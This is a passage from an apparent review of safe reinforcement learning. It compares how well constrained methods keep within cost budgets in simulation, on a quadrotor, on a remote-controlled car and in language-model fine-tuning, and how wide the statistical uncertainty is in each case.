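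Dey and colleagues ran three seeds on each of eight tasks and tested each trained policy for 128 episodes. The permeable barrier met the cost budget on seven tasks and exceeded it by 2 on PointGoal. PPO-Lagrangian met the budget on six, and its cost oscillated during training. Both methods met the budget on four tasks besides the humanoid task, where no policy incurred any cost. On those four, the permeable barrier's return was only 1 to 8 per cent higher. On PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian had a higher return (15 against 12) and a lower cost (20 against 27).

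### Physical machines and language models

Violations can break a real machine, so researchers often train in simulation and put only the finished policy on the machine, as Tan and colleagues did with their quadrotor. It flew 12 legs with one intrusion, so the true rate could be as high as 34 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The physical test therefore cannot confirm the much lower rate they measured in simulation, or show how often the learner became unsafe again during training.

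Wendl and colleagues trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car, so their experiment provides evidence about safety during learning. SOOPER stayed within its cost budget in all five runs, but with so few runs the failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent per run, at 95 per cent confidence. Neither trial met the assumptions of its theorem.

Chen and colleagues tracked the cost constraint throughout language-model fine-tuning. The smallest estimated spare budget was 0.025, within one standard error of zero, but this is probably an underestimate because it is the lowest of 300 noisy estimates. If the errors were independent, a true spare budget of about 0.17 at every update would typically produce the same minimum.

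The test trained only eight parameters, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes millions or billions, and the proof would demand far more data at that scale.
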